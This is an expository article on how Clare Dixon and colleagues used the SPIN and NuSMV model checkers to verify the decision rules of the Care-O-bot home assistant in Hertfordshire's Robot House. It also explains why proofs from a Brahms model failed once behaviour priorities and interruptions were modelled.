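# Clare Dixon's model checking of the Care-O-bot home robot assistant

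## What was being checked, and what does model checking do?

Between 2013 and 2017 Clare Dixon, a computer scientist then at the University of Liverpool, worked with colleagues there and at the University of Hertfordshire to test the rules a home robot, the Care-O-bot, uses to choose what to do next. They used model checking, which automatically tests whether a stated property holds on every possible run of a finite model of a system. A typical property is "if the person tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually gets there". The robot was a physical machine in a real house, and the rules came from the code that Hertfordshire's researchers used in experiments with people.

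The team built two kinds of model. Matt Webster, a research associate at Liverpool, led the work on the first, which was written in Brahms, a language for modelling people and robots that work together. The team then checked it with the model checker SPIN. Webster, Dixon and colleagues described this work in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (2014) and in a longer case study, *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2015). Dixon led the work on the second model, which the team wrote by hand for another model checker, NuSMV. Dixon, Webster and colleagues published that work in 2014 as *The fridge door is open*. It won the Springer Best Paper Award at that year's TAROS, a robotics conference held in Birmingham, according to the project's website, RoboSafe. Michael Fisher headed the Liverpool side, and Joe Saunders and Kerstin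 Dautenhahn worked on the robot and the house at Hertfordshire. The last paper in the series, *CRutoN* (2017), by Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, describes software that writes the NuSMV model automatically.

This work was part of a larger project, Trustworthy Robotic Assistants. The University of Liverpool's *Making robots more trustworthy* (2013) gives its budget as £1.2 million, from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. For the project, Liverpool did formal verification, the mathematical analysis of everything a system can do. Model checking is one form of it. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran large numbers of tests in simulation, and Hertfordshire studied how people responded to the robots.

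The project combined formal verification, simulation and user studies because each method has limitations. In *Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?*, the project's opening statement, Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues wrote that formal verification can go through all of the robot's possible choices but "uses a vastly simplified environmental model". Simulation has more realistic surroundings, but it tries only selected cases and, unlike user studies, involves no real people.

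### The robot and the house

Hertfordshire's Robot House is a three-bedroom suburban house near Hatfield with ordinary furniture and more than 50 sensors. Webster and colleagues write that the sensors detect such things as an open fridge door, an open cupboard drawer, a flushing toilet or someone sitting on a chair. The robot's rules can use these readings, so the robot can react to an open fridge without being near the kitchen.

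The Care-O-bot is a commercial product of Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute that conceived it as a "robot butler". It has a jointed arm with a three-fingered gripper, a movable torso, stereo sensors for eyes, and a tray that it can raise and lower. It speaks through a text-to-speech program and offers the person choices on a touch screen. Its lights are yellow while it moves and white when it has stopped.

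### How the robot decides

The robot chooses what to do from a database of 31 default behaviours. Each behaviour is a named group of rules made up of preconditions, which are true or false at any given moment, and a sequence of actions that the robot carries out if the preconditions hold. Some preconditions concern the house, such as whether the television is on. Others concern flags, true-or-false variables that the robot's software uses to record what has already happened or what the person has asked for.

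The behaviour that gave the NuSMV paper its title has the name S1-alertFridgeDoor. These are its rules, in plain words, with their numbers from the database:

| Rule | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | precondition | The fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds |
| 31 | precondition | The flag GOAL-fridgeUserAlerted is false |
| 32 | action | Turn the light yellow |
| 34 | action | Move to the living room and wait until the move is complete |
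| 35 | action | Turn the light white and wait |
| 36 | action | Say "The fridge door is open!" and wait until the speech ends |
| 37–39 | action | Set the flags for going to the charger, the table and the sofa to false |
| 40 | action | Offer two choices on the screen: go to the kitchen, or wait here |
| 41 | action | Set GOAL-fridgeUserAlerted to true |

The 30-second delay in rule 27 keeps the robot from setting off whenever someone opens the fridge briefly. Once the robot has given its warning, rule 41 makes the precondition in rule 31 false, and the behaviour cannot start again until something resets the flag. Without rule 41, the robot would keep announcing the open door for as long as it stayed open. Rules 37 to 39 drop any other errand. Rule 34 always sends the robot to the living room, and no precondition requires anyone to be there to hear the warning.

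Flags also let one behaviour trigger another. When the person picks "go to the kitchen" on the screen, the robot runs S1-Set-GoToKitchen, which has no preconditions and involves no movement. It sets the flag GOAL-gotoKitchen to true and a flag for waiting to false. S1-gotoKitchen has one precondition, that GOAL-gotoKitchen is true. When it runs, the robot turns its light yellow, lowers its tray, moves to the kitchen entrance, raises its tray, turns its light white and sets GOAL-gotoKitchen back to false. This leaves a gap between the person's choice and the robot's first movement, when the robot has recorded the request but not begun to act on it.

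What happens in that gap depends on priorities. The robot carries out one behaviour at a time, and each has a fixed priority, a number from 0 to 90. When the preconditions of several behaviours hold at once, the one with the highest priority runs, and ties fall at random. Each behaviour is also either interruptible or not. An interruptible behaviour stops partway if one with a higher priority becomes eligible, whereas any other runs to its end whatever happens in the meantime. A few values from the table that Dixon and colleagues published:

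| Behaviour | Priority | Interruptible |
|---|---|---|
| answerDoorBell | 70 | no |
| S1-alertFridgeDoor | 60 | no |
| S1-Med-5PM-Remind | 50 | yes |
| S1-gotoKitchen | 40 | yes |
| S1-watchTV | 30 | yes |

Paul Gainer, a Liverpool student whom Dixon supervised, described the scheduler's procedure in *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*. No formal specification of the robot's behaviours existed, so he had to work out the procedure from the rules and from correspondence with Hertfordshire. The scheduler runs in a loop, and on each pass it collects the behaviours whose preconditions hold. If the robot is idle or has just finished something, the scheduler picks the behaviour with the highest priority. If the robot is in the middle of an interruptible behaviour and a higher-priority one is eligible, the scheduler switches to that one. The robot then performs a single action, and the loop begins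 again.

A robot on its way to the kitchen (priority 40) will abandon the trip when the fridge door has been open for half a minute (60). If the doorbell (70) rings while the robot is giving the fridge warning, the robot finishes the warning first, because that behaviour is not interruptible. If both had become eligible while the robot was idle, it would have responded to the doorbell first. Under the published priorities, the fridge warning can also interrupt a reminder to take medicine, which may not be what a designer would want. The 31 behaviours can interact in so many ways that nobody is likely to think of them all by reading the database or watching the robot for an afternoon.

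### Model checking with two variables

A model checker takes two inputs, a model and a property. The model is a finite set of states, with a list of which states can follow which. Each state assigns a value to every variable. The property is written as a logical formula. If the property holds on every run of the model, the program reports that it is true. Otherwise, the program can print a counterexample, a run on which the property fails. Model checking covers every run of the model, whereas an experiment with the real robot shows what happened on the runs that someone observed.

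The formulas belong to linear temporal logic, which some of the papers call PTL. It is ordinary true-or-false logic with added operators for time. Take a run to be an endless sequence of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let *p* be any statement about a state. The papers use three operators:

- X *p*, "in the next moment *p*", is true at moment *i* if *p* is true at moment *i* + 1.
- F *p*, "eventually *p*", is true at moment *i* if *p* is true at some moment *k* ≥ *i*.
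- G *p*, "always *p*", is true at moment *i* if *p* is true at every moment *k* ≥ *i*.

Because of the "≥", both "eventually" and "always" include the present. For example, "eventually the robot is in the kitchen" is true if the robot is already there.

In the 2015 lectures *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*, Dixon taught model checking using a robot with just two variables. The variable *send* is true when the person sends the robot to the kitchen, and *kitchen* is true when the robot is there. At the start, *kitchen* is false. If *send* is true now, *kitchen* is true in the next moment; if *send* is false, *kitchen* keeps its present value. No rule governs *send*, so it can be true or false at every moment, and the model checker has to explore both possibilities. This nondeterminism is how a model represents a person whose choices nobody can predict.

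Two variables give four states, and each state has two possible successors, one with *send* true and one with *send* false. Dixon put three properties to NuSMV:

1. G(*send* → F *kitchen*): whenever the person sends the robot, it eventually is in the kitchen. This holds.
2. G(*send* → X G *kitchen*): whenever the person sends the robot, it is in the kitchen from the next moment on, for ever. This holds too, since nothing in the model ever takes the robot out again.
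3. F *kitchen*: the robot eventually is in the kitchen. This fails.

For the third property, NuSMV printed a one-state counterexample, in which *send* and *kitchen* are both false, and a note that the run loops there. Nobody ever sends the robot, and it stays where it is. Nothing is wrong with this robot, but the counterexample shows that the property was too strong, because it required the robot to arrive even if nobody sent it.

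The model checker looks for a run that satisfies the *negation* of the property, because trying runs one by one would never end. The negation of F *kitchen* is G ¬*kitchen*, "the robot is never in the kitchen". The model checker builds a small machine, called an automaton, that accepts exactly the runs for which this is true, and combines it with the model. Only the two states where *kitchen* is false remain. The state where *send* is true has no next step, because the robot would have to be in the kitchen a moment later. The state where *send* is false has a step back to itself, and repeating that step forever is a complete run. The robot is never in the kitchen during this run, so the original property is false.

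The first property, by contrast, is true of every run. Its negation would require a run on which, at some moment, *send* is true and *kitchen* is false from then on. No such run exists in the model, because *send* puts the robot in the kitchen one moment later. The search always ends because the model has finitely many states. If any run fails, there is a failing run that consists of some opening steps followed by a loop.

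Whether a property holds also depends on the model's assumptions about what can happen. Dixon's lectures start from a looser version of the same robot, in which *kitchen* may take either value in the next moment if *send* is false, so the robot can wander. The first property still holds in this version, but the second fails because the robot may leave the kitchen as soon as the person stops sending it there.

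### Why decisions and not movement

This kind of model checker needs a finite model that advances in separate steps. The Care-O-bot's priorities, flags and preconditions nearly have that form already, but its position and speed vary continuously, and Dixon's lectures list the handling of such real-valued quantities among the open problems of model checking robots. When a rule orders a move to the living room, separate navigation software finds the route and avoids obstacles, so the team could model the rules without the navigation. In the NuSMV model, the whole journey is a change in the value of one variable, *location*.

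Dixon and colleagues defend this as a general policy, arguing that verification of this or more complex systems should focus on high-level control. In the 2014 paper, Webster and colleagues proposed simulation-based testing for the arm, for instance to find out whether it would hit anything while handing over an object. This division of labour seems sensible, but a proof that the robot reaches the living room assumes that the wheels and the navigation work, and no result about the rules can show that the robot will not bump into someone on the way.

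The authors distinguish safety from trustworthiness. They consider a robot safe if it does nothing that unnecessarily endangers the person. Trustworthiness is broader and depends partly on the user's perception. People must also see the robot as safe, useful and reliable, and it must not do anything they would find unpleasant or unfriendly. Dixon (2020), in the talk *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, lists three failures that raise legal and ethical questions: the robot spills a hot drink on someone, does not remind the person to take their medicine, or does not go to the kitchen when told.

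The decision rules directly affect whether the robot ignores an instruction or misses a reminder. An ignored instruction will seldom hurt anybody, but a person whose robot ignores instructions will soon stop relying on it. A missed reminder could do real harm, and whether the robot gives the reminder depends on preconditions and priorities. Whether it spills a drink depends mostly on its arms, tray and wheels, but the rules play some part, since the behaviour that lowers the tray requires the tray to be empty. In her lectures, Dixon writes the corresponding requirement as G ¬(*lower_tray* ∧ ¬*tray_empty*), which means that the robot never lowers the tray with something on it.

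## What did the Brahms and SPIN models prove?

Webster and colleagues used SPIN to prove four properties of the Care-O-bot's rules. The robot goes to the kitchen when told to, goes to the sofa when told to, offers to watch television with a person who is watching it, and registers at 5 p.m. that the person's medicine is due. All four held in every version of the model that the team checked. The assurance this gives depends on how faithfully the model reproduces the rules and on what the simulated person can do.

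### From the database to SPIN

The rule for lowering the tray is short enough to follow through the whole translation. The rule in the robot's database starts with two queries that check whether variables 500 (the tray is raised) and 504 (the tray is empty) both equal 1. If they do, the robot turns its light yellow, lowers the tray, turns its light white, and sets variable 500 to 0 and variable 501 (the tray is lowered) to 1. It also waits about a second at two points so that the light does not turn white while the tray is still moving.

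The team rewrote all the rules in IF–THEN form and then as workframes, the Brahms construct that says what an agent does when a condition holds. A program called BrahmsToPromela then turned the Brahms model into Promela, SPIN's input language. Three parts of the tray rule look like this at each stage:

| Stage | Test that the tray is raised | Lower the tray | Record that it is no longer raised |
|---|---|---|---|
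| Database | `sensorId=500 AND value = 1` | `tray,0,down,,wait` | `cond,0,500,0` |
| IF–THEN rule | `tray_is_raised` | `move_tray(lowered_position)` | `set(tray_is_raised,false)` |
| Brahms | `current.trayIsRaised = true` | `lowerTray()` | `conclude((current.trayIsRaised = false))` |
| Promela | test of a true-or-false variable | a positive number | a negative number |

Richard Stocker wrote the translator as a doctoral student at Liverpool, where Dixon was one of his supervisors. Stocker (2013) explains the numbers in the last row in *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*. The translator turns a workframe into a list of numbers in Promela. The first few give its identifier, whether its condition currently holds, its priority and whether it can repeat. The rest are its steps. A positive number represents an activity and gives its duration, while a negative number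 represents a change to a particular variable. The model therefore represents lowering the tray only as the passing of some time (four units in the 2014 version) followed by an update to the variables, and does not include the possibility that the tray jams.

Webster and colleagues wrote the model in Brahms instead of directly in Promela because Brahms workframes closely resemble the robot's rules, which made mistakes less likely when rewriting them, and because the translator to Promela already existed. Most rules became a single workframe. The exceptions were mainly rules in which the robot asks the person a question on the touch screen, which needed one workframe for the question and another for acting on the answer.

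In her 2015 lectures, Dixon gives the further reason that a model written by hand for NuSMV is of little use for a robot with a different control system, and that the team's NuSMV model had no proper representation of the person. Maarten Sierhuis devised Brahms, and its early uses included modelling a telephone exchange. NASA's Ames Research Center later developed it further, and NASA researchers had used it to simulate astronauts working with robots. The Liverpool group later verified Brahms models of astronauts and rovers in *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations* (Webster, Dennis and colleagues, 2020).

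### The person, the house and the clock

A Brahms model consists of agents, each with its own workframes. The first model of the Robot House had five agents: the person, the robot, the house, the environment and a clock. The house agent holds the sensor readings, and the clock agent sends the time to the others. A scheduler synchronises the agents by finding which current activity will finish first and moving the time forward to that point.

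Each agent's beliefs are represented here as variables that hold its own version of the facts. The formulas therefore need a belief operator, which ordinary temporal logic lacks. `B_robot x` means the robot believes *x*, and `B_robot B_person x` means the robot believes the person believes *x*. In Promela, each belief is an array with one entry for every agent, so a nested belief is one more true-or-false value for SPIN to look up.

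The simulated person has six options: sit down and watch television, go to the living room, go to the kitchen, send the robot to the kitchen, send the robot to the living room, or do nothing. The 2014 model covers an afternoon from noon to 6 p.m. The 2015 case study extends it to 9 p.m. and has the person choose once an hour. Nine choices among six options give about ten million possible sequences, far more than anyone could test in the house.

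Brahms models the person's choices with probabilities. The person has five workframes, which Brahms tries in order of priority. Each one updates a belief with a fixed "certainty", the percentage chance that the update happens. If the update fails, Brahms tries the next workframe, and if all five fail, the person does nothing.

SPIN does not appear to use the percentages. Stocker lists certainties as one of two ways to make a Brahms model nondeterministic. For a performance test, he also wrote a small Promela equivalent of an agent that may or may not add one to a counter, and it chooses between adding one and skipping with no probabilities attached. A certainty of 20% would thus become two branches, both of which SPIN explores, and 1% or 99% would give the same model. Stocker's formal rules for Brahms also omit these probabilities. This helps in proving that something always happens, because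 the proof does not depend on a guess about how often people watch television. But the results cannot include probabilities, such as the chance of a long delay before the robot obeys.

### The four properties

In words, the properties in the 2015 case study are:

1. **Kitchen.** Whenever the robot believes that the person has told it to go to the kitchen, it eventually believes that it is there.
2. **Sofa.** Whenever the robot believes that the person has told it to go to the living room sofa, it eventually believes that it is there.
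3. **Television.** Suppose the house believes that someone has been on the sofa for at least an hour and that the television is drawing more than 10 watts, and the robot believes that it has not yet asked about watching television. Then the robot eventually believes that it is at the sofa and has asked.
4. **Medicine.** Whenever the clock agent believes that it is 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that the medicine is due.

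The kitchen property as a formula is:

`G (B_robot B_person guiGoToKitchen → F B_robot (location = Kitchen))`

In the 2014 paper, the television property required only that the sofa be occupied and the television be on. The team added the one-hour condition so that the robot would ask at most once an hour.

The medicine property is weaker than the requirement Webster and colleagues derive it from, which is that the robot remind the person to take the medicine at the correct time. The formula concerns only a variable inside the robot, so a robot that registered the time but never spoke would satisfy it. So would a robot that registered the time hours late, because "eventually" sets no deadline. Later in the case study, Webster and colleagues write that they have shown the robot will always remind the person at 5 p.m., but the formula does not establish that.

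A closer formula would have been that the *person* eventually believes the medicine is due. Stocker looked at the recipient's beliefs in his own study of a home-care robot because he had found it difficult to verify with this tool that one agent sends another a message.

All four properties have the form "if one thing happens, another eventually follows." None has the usual form of a safety requirement, "something bad never happens." For example, the model included the tray rule, but the team did not report checking that the robot never lowers a loaded tray.

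### The first results

Webster and colleagues checked the 2014 model on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. For each of the kitchen, sofa and medicine properties, SPIN explored 652,573 states in 20 to 21 seconds, using about 10 GB of memory. For the television property, which has a more complicated formula, it explored 746,497 states in 30.7 seconds, using 11.6 GB.

Memory was a much tighter limit than time. The figures work out at roughly 15 kilobytes per state, and the authors expected that a more complex model, such as one with more rules, would probably run out of memory on the laptop. Memory use was high partly because the translator gives every agent a belief about every attribute of every other agent, whether or not the agent uses it. Stocker's tests with simple counting agents had already suggested this, since each extra agent made every state larger and the checking slower.

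For the 2015 case study, the team used SPIN's hash compression, which stores states in a shorter form. The same kind of check then took about 400 MB of memory and 10 seconds. The number of states for the kitchen property also fell by about half, to 302,160, even though the simulated day was three hours longer. Compression would not normally cause this, so the team had probably changed the model too.

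### A more realistic person

The team had memory to spare, so it could work on what it saw as the main weakness, the simulated person. This person has only six options and never goes to bed or leaves the house. Nobody rings the doorbell either, so the robot's behaviour for answering it never competes with its other behaviours.

To find out what people do in the Robot House, the researchers had one person live there for about four days and 11 hours in May 2013. Software worked out the person's activities from 59 sensors. If the bed sensor was on, for instance, the person was in bed, and if the bedroom lamp had then been off for at least five seconds, the person was asleep. The resulting log has 569 entries, each recording the start or end of an activity. The team used it to build three more environment models, and SPIN proved all four properties in each of them. These are the figures for the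 kitchen property:

| Environment model | What the person does | States | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Chooses among six options | 302,160 | 9.9 |
| Replay | Repeats the first 21 hours of the log | 114,501 | 8.4 |
| Extended | Chooses among 26 activities | 1,122,836 | 107 |
| Combined | Chooses among 133 combinations of activities | 4,470,619 | 872 |

To replay the log, a small Java program turned each entry into a workframe that starts or ends the same activity at the same time in the model. For example, when the clock reaches 36,196 seconds, or 9:07:06 on the first morning, the person begins preparing food and a hot drink. The whole log produced more than 500 workframes. Brahms could simulate it in 10 seconds, but SPIN could not check it because the translator uses symbolic names to track what the agents are doing, and the full log needed more than the 255 names SPIN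 allows in a declaration. The longest stretch that fitted was the first 21 hours, from the person going to bed just after 11 p.m. to about 8 p.m. the next day.

A replay has only one run, so model checking loses its main advantage, and the results don't cover a day on which the person does something else. Checking a replay is still more rigorous than reading through a simulation's output, because SPIN tests the exact formula. Webster and colleagues also suggest using it to test the model against the real robot, observed over the same 21 hours. If a property holds in the model but fails in the house, the model is wrong. They do not report making that comparison.

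The replay may also not test the kitchen and sofa properties at all. Both are "if ... then" statements, which are true whenever their condition never arises, so they hold trivially on a day when nobody gives the robot an instruction. The case study does not mention any instructions in those 21 hours. For the next model, the team had to add four of the original choices that were missing from the log, probably including the two instructions to the robot.

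Stocker had guarded against this kind of empty success in his home-care study. Before relying on the property that the toilet eventually gets flushed after use, he checked that the simulated man, Bob, does use it. He also included a property that should fail, to check that SPIN could detect a failure, and it found a counterexample. The Care-O-bot papers report no such checks for their four properties.

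In the extended model, the person can choose freely among 22 activities from the log and the four added ones. This restores the nondeterminism and gives the model roughly three times as many states as the original. Its flaw is that the person does only one thing at a time, while activities in the log can overlap. One morning, the log has the person entering the bathroom at 5:25:46, using the toilet from 5:26:01 to 5:26:56 and leaving at 5:27:05, so two activities were going on at once for nearly a minute.

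The team handled overlaps by treating each combination of simultaneous activities as a single activity. The bathroom visit becomes a sequence of states: nothing, in the bathroom, in the bathroom and using the toilet, in the bathroom, nothing. Another Java program went through the log, listed the activities under way at each recorded time, and named each of the 133 distinct sets it found. One of them is sitting in the dining area while having a meal and taking medicine.

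Checking this model involved almost 15 times as many states as checking the original, and the time rose from 10 seconds to nearly 15 minutes. This result is the strongest of the four. The simulated person can move between combinations in orders that the real person never followed, but this doesn't weaken the result, because a property that holds on every run also holds on the realistic ones. However, the combinations come from a single person over less than five days. Anything that person did not do in that time, such as falling or having a visitor, is missing unless the team added it.

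Dixon and her co-authors conclude that each model gives some assurance that the robot is safe for one person in the house, and that the four together give more. "Safe" overstates the result, since none of the properties rules out a dangerous action. Elsewhere they describe the four properties more modestly, as a small subset of the robot's requirements that is enough for a proof of concept.

### What the proofs take for granted

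Every property concerns beliefs, and Webster and colleagues assume that the sensors are completely accurate, so every agent believes whatever is true. The model therefore doesn't distinguish between the robot being in the kitchen and only believing that it is, but the difference matters in a real house. If the sofa sensor fails, the house agent never registers that anyone is sitting there, and the robot never comes. The television property still holds, because its condition never arises.

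The case study's model also simplifies the person's replies. When the robot offers to watch television, the touch screen gives three choices: watch together, send the robot back to its charging station, or let it carry on with its current task. In the model, the person always chooses to watch together. This matters little for the television property, which is satisfied once the robot has asked, but it means SPIN never explored what the robot does after a refusal.

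The proofs also depend on the translation from Brahms to Promela, which nobody has formally proved correct. Translating a language reliably requires a formal semantics, an exact account of what a program in that language does at each step. Brahms had none until Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues wrote one. Brahms is proprietary, and they had no access to its source code, so they worked out the semantics by running small simulations, studying the output and consulting Sierhuis about the design. NASA engineers who used Brahms regularly then confirmed the semantics and based their own verification tool on it.

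Stocker tested the translator by comparing SPIN's simulations with those of Brahms, step by step, as he added each feature. Once the models became too large for this, he compared a handful of samples. This is reasonable testing, but it doesn't rule out differences, and Stocker describes one in his thesis. A Brahms workframe is supposed to pick at random one agent or object that fits a description, but the Promela version takes the first it finds. SPIN then explores fewer runs than Brahms allows, so a property could hold in the translation but fail in the original. This difference may never have mattered with one person and one robot in the house. Dixon points out that the team's NuSMV models have no formal proof of correctness either.

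The most serious omission is how the robot chooses between behaviours. In her lectures, Dixon describes the Brahms model as a first attempt that does not capture the behaviours' priorities or how one interrupts another. Brahms can represent both, since it suspends a workframe when a more important one becomes eligible, and the team was working on adding them. But every robot workframe printed in the two papers and the lectures has priority 10, although the fridge warning ranks well above the television offer in the robot's database.

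The lectures also simplify the rules for the fridge warning. When the person answers the warning by choosing "go to the kitchen", a single workframe takes the robot there. In the database, the choice only sets a flag, and a separate behaviour has to be selected before the robot moves. The lectures' model therefore leaves much less opportunity for something more urgent to happen between the request and the journey. Similar properties fail in the NuSMV model, which includes both priorities and interruptions.

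## Why did similar properties fail in "The fridge door is open"?

In the model that Dixon and colleagues built for this paper, a robot told to go to the kitchen may never get there. The team had earlier used a Brahms model and SPIN to prove that it always does. This time they instead translated the behaviours by hand into input for NuSMV, included priorities and interruptions, and let the house's sensors change at any moment. More urgent behaviours can therefore take precedence over the trip to the kitchen, and on some runs they always do.

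### Why the team started again

Dixon and colleagues describe the Brahms work as a preliminary attempt with several drawbacks. Someone has to write a Brahms model first, and the translation to Promela carries over features of Brahms that the Care-O-bot's rules don't need. These features made the models larger than necessary and the checks slow, even for simple properties. Nondeterminism was awkward to model, and the Brahms model had no priorities or interruptions.

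Translating by hand takes longer and is more error-prone, but it let the team decide how much detail to keep and make any sensor nondeterministic. The resulting model has 130,593 reachable states (states that some run can get to), a fifth of the number SPIN explored for the first Brahms model, even though more can happen at any moment. Each check took 6.4 to 12.3 seconds on a PC with 4 GB of main memory, compared with 20 to 31 seconds on one with 16 GB. "The fridge door is open" attributes this to avoiding the Brahms constructs and leaving out short delays, so part of the improvement comes from modelling time less precisely.

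### How the NuSMV model works

The robot's flags become true-or-false variables. Anything with more than two possible values, such as the colour of the light or the person's choice on the touch screen, gets a variable with a list of values. For example, *location* can be the living room, the television, the sofa, the table, the kitchen or the charging station. Three more variables keep track of the behaviours:

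- *schedule* names the behaviour that the scheduler has selected.
- *execute* names the behaviour that the robot is carrying out, if it has more than one step.
- *execute_step* records how far the robot has got with it.

Priority comes from the order of a list. To find the next value of *schedule*, NuSMV goes down a list of cases, each of which pairs a behaviour with its preconditions, and takes the first case whose preconditions hold. The team put the behaviours with higher priorities nearer the top. With most of the cases left out, the list looks like this:

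| If these preconditions hold | Select |
|---|---|
| The doorbell has rung | checkBell (80) |
| The flag for answering the door is true | answerDoorBell (70) |
| The fridge door is open and GOAL-fridgeUserAlerted is false | S1-alertFridgeDoor (60) |
| GOAL-gotoKitchen is true | S1-gotoKitchen (40) |

If the bell has rung and the person has also asked for the kitchen, NuSMV stops at the first row. Under a separate rule from Dixon's lectures, the selected behaviour waits if it cannot interrupt the one already running.

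Each behaviour is a chain of states. The fridge warning begins when its preconditions hold and *schedule* names it, and then goes through seven changes:

| Change | New values | *execute_step* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The light is yellow and *execute* names the fridge warning | step1 |
| 2 | *location* is the living room | step2 |
| 3 | The light is white | step3 |
| 4 | The robot says "The fridge door is open!" | step4 |
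| 5 | The flags for the charger, the table and the sofa are false | step5 |
| 6 | The person's choice is either "go to the kitchen" or "wait here" | step6 |
| 7 | GOAL-fridgeUserAlerted is true | |

The chain splits at the sixth change because the person may choose either option, and NuSMV explores both. The published diagram shows the flag as false at the end, which contradicts the robot's rule. This is probably a drawing error.

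The model represents only what the sensors would detect, not the person in the house. Four variables stand for the television being on, the sofa being occupied, the fridge door being open and the doorbell ringing, and each can be true or false at any moment. Dixon points out that the doorbell could therefore ring at every moment, or the television could turn on, then turn off and stay off for ever. The sensors are also independent of one another in the model, although they would not be in a house with one occupant.

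The model treats time coarsely, leaving out delays and time limits of a minute or less. These include the 30 seconds for which the fridge door has to be open, so in the model the warning is due as soon as the door opens. The rule for offering to watch television requires GOAL-watchTV to have been false for 60 minutes, which the team tracked using a variable with the values 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes. Five-minute steps would have been more precise but made the model larger.

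### The seven properties

For each property, Dixon and colleagues state the result they expected and why. All seven came out as expected:

| | Property | Expected | Outcome | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whenever the fridge door is open and GOAL-fridgeUserAlerted is false, the robot eventually is in the living room and then gives the warning | False | False | 11.1 |
| 2 | The same, provided that the scheduler has selected the fridge warning | True | True | 12.3 |
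| 3 | Whenever the person chooses "go to the kitchen", the robot eventually is in the kitchen | False | False | 7.7 |
| 4 | The same, provided that the scheduler selects S1-gotoKitchen at some point | False | False | 9.3 |
| 5 | Whenever the sofa is occupied, the television is on and GOAL-watchTV has been false for 60 minutes, the robot eventually is at the sofa and offers to watch television | False | False | 11.6 |
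| 6 | Whenever the robot carries out the behaviour for raising its tray, the tray eventually is up, and the flag for a raised tray is then true | True | True | 6.4 |
| 7 | Whenever the robot is carrying out S1-gotoKitchen, its tray is not moving and the preconditions of the fridge warning hold, it is no longer carrying out S1-gotoKitchen in the next moment | True | True | 6.9 |

Properties 1 and 2 differ by a single condition. As formulas, with shortened names, they are:

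1. G((*fridge_open* ∧ ¬*alerted*) → F(*location* = *livingroom* ∧ F *say* = *warning*))
2. G((*fridge_open* ∧ ¬*alerted* ∧ *schedule* = *alert_fridge*) → F(*location* = *livingroom* ∧ F *say* = *warning*))

Property 1 fails because the preconditions only make the warning eligible, and the scheduler may choose something more urgent, such as answering the doorbell. A failing run can be harmless. For example, the fridge door might be open for one moment while the robot is answering the doorbell, then be shut and never opened again. The robot never gives the warning, but nobody needs it. The property is too strong, like the requirement in Dixon's two-variable example that the robot must reach the kitchen even if nobody sends it.

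Property 2 holds because the scheduler has already chosen the warning and nothing can interrupt it, even if someone shuts the door a moment later. In that case, the robot still goes to the living room and announces that the fridge door is open. The real rules would have the same effect, since they check the door only before the behaviour starts.

Property 4 also assumes that the scheduler selects the behaviour in question, but it fails because the trip to the kitchen, unlike the fridge warning, can be interrupted. If the bell rings after the robot has set off, the robot abandons the trip. Property 7 confirms that the model handles interruptions this way, since the fridge warning's preconditions are enough to stop the trip within one time step. The robot does not necessarily give the warning next, because the bell might be ringing too.

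Property 7 makes an exception for the tray because the robot lowers and raises it through separate behaviours that are not interruptible, even when they are part of an interruptible trip. Property 6 holds for the same reason.

### A run on which the robot never reaches the kitchen

Dixon and colleagues switched off NuSMV's counterexamples when they timed the checks, and their paper includes none. The run below is therefore an illustration, derived from the rules as Gainer lists them. The robot is in the living room and has just given the fridge warning. The doorbell then starts to ring and never stops.

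1. The person chooses "go to the kitchen" on the touch screen.
2. GOAL-gotoKitchen becomes true, and the robot finishes the last step of the fridge warning.
3. S1-gotoKitchen (priority 40) is now eligible, but so is checkBell (80), whose only action is to set the flag for answering the door. The scheduler selects checkBell.
4. The robot sets the flag. The bell is still ringing, which is the only precondition of checkBell, so checkBell is eligible again and still outranks the trip to the kitchen.
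5. Step 4 repeats for ever, and *location* never changes.

Taken literally, the rules would not even let this robot announce the bell, because answerDoorBell has priority 70 and checkBell always comes first.

A single ring would not be enough to make property 3 fail. Of the behaviours that the scheduler can select, only S1-gotoKitchen sets GOAL-gotoKitchen back to false, and it does so at the end, once the robot has arrived. If the robot is interrupted on the way, the flag therefore stays true and the robot sets out again after the interruption. If S1-gotoKitchen cleared the flag on departure, one ring could cancel the trip permanently. Dixon warns in her lectures that interruptible behaviours need care over when flags are reset.

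The kitchen property fails only on runs where something else keeps taking priority forever. For property 4 to fail, there must also be a gap long enough for the scheduler to select the trip. For example, if the bell rang every time the robot set off for the kitchen and was silent otherwise, the robot would set off infinitely often but never arrive.

### Why the two models disagree

Properties 3 and 5 correspond to the kitchen and television properties that Webster and colleagues proved with the first Brahms model. Dixon and colleagues write that they cannot prove any of the four properties in Webster's paper, but they give results only for these two.

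The authors name two differences between the models. The first is the environment. In the Brahms model, the doorbell never rang, and the only nondeterminism came from the simulated person, who chose one thing at a time. According to the authors, only one behaviour could therefore become eligible at once, though 5 p.m. may be an exception, since the medicine falls due whatever the person is doing. In the NuSMV model, several behaviours can become eligible together. The second difference is that the NuSMV model includes priorities and interruptions.

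These two differences depend on each other, because priorities matter only when behaviours compete. Adding priorities to the Brahms model without changing its environment would probably have had little effect. The later case study by Webster and colleagues doesn't show which difference mattered more. Its simulated person had far more to do and all four properties still held, but the robot workframes printed in the paper still had equal priorities.

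The case study does not include *The fridge door is open* among its 18 references, although the two papers share five authors and the case study was last revised in January 2015, after the other paper had appeared. Someone who read only the case study would not learn that the same team had been unable to prove these properties in a model with priorities. This omission is serious because the case study presents its four proofs as grounds for confidence in the robot.

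One reading of the disagreement is that the Brahms environment was too uneventful. The proofs succeeded because nothing urgent ever happened, whereas in a real house people ring the doorbell and leave the fridge open. The other reading is that the NuSMV environment is too permissive, because it allows the doorbell to keep ringing forever, which wouldn't happen with a real visitor.

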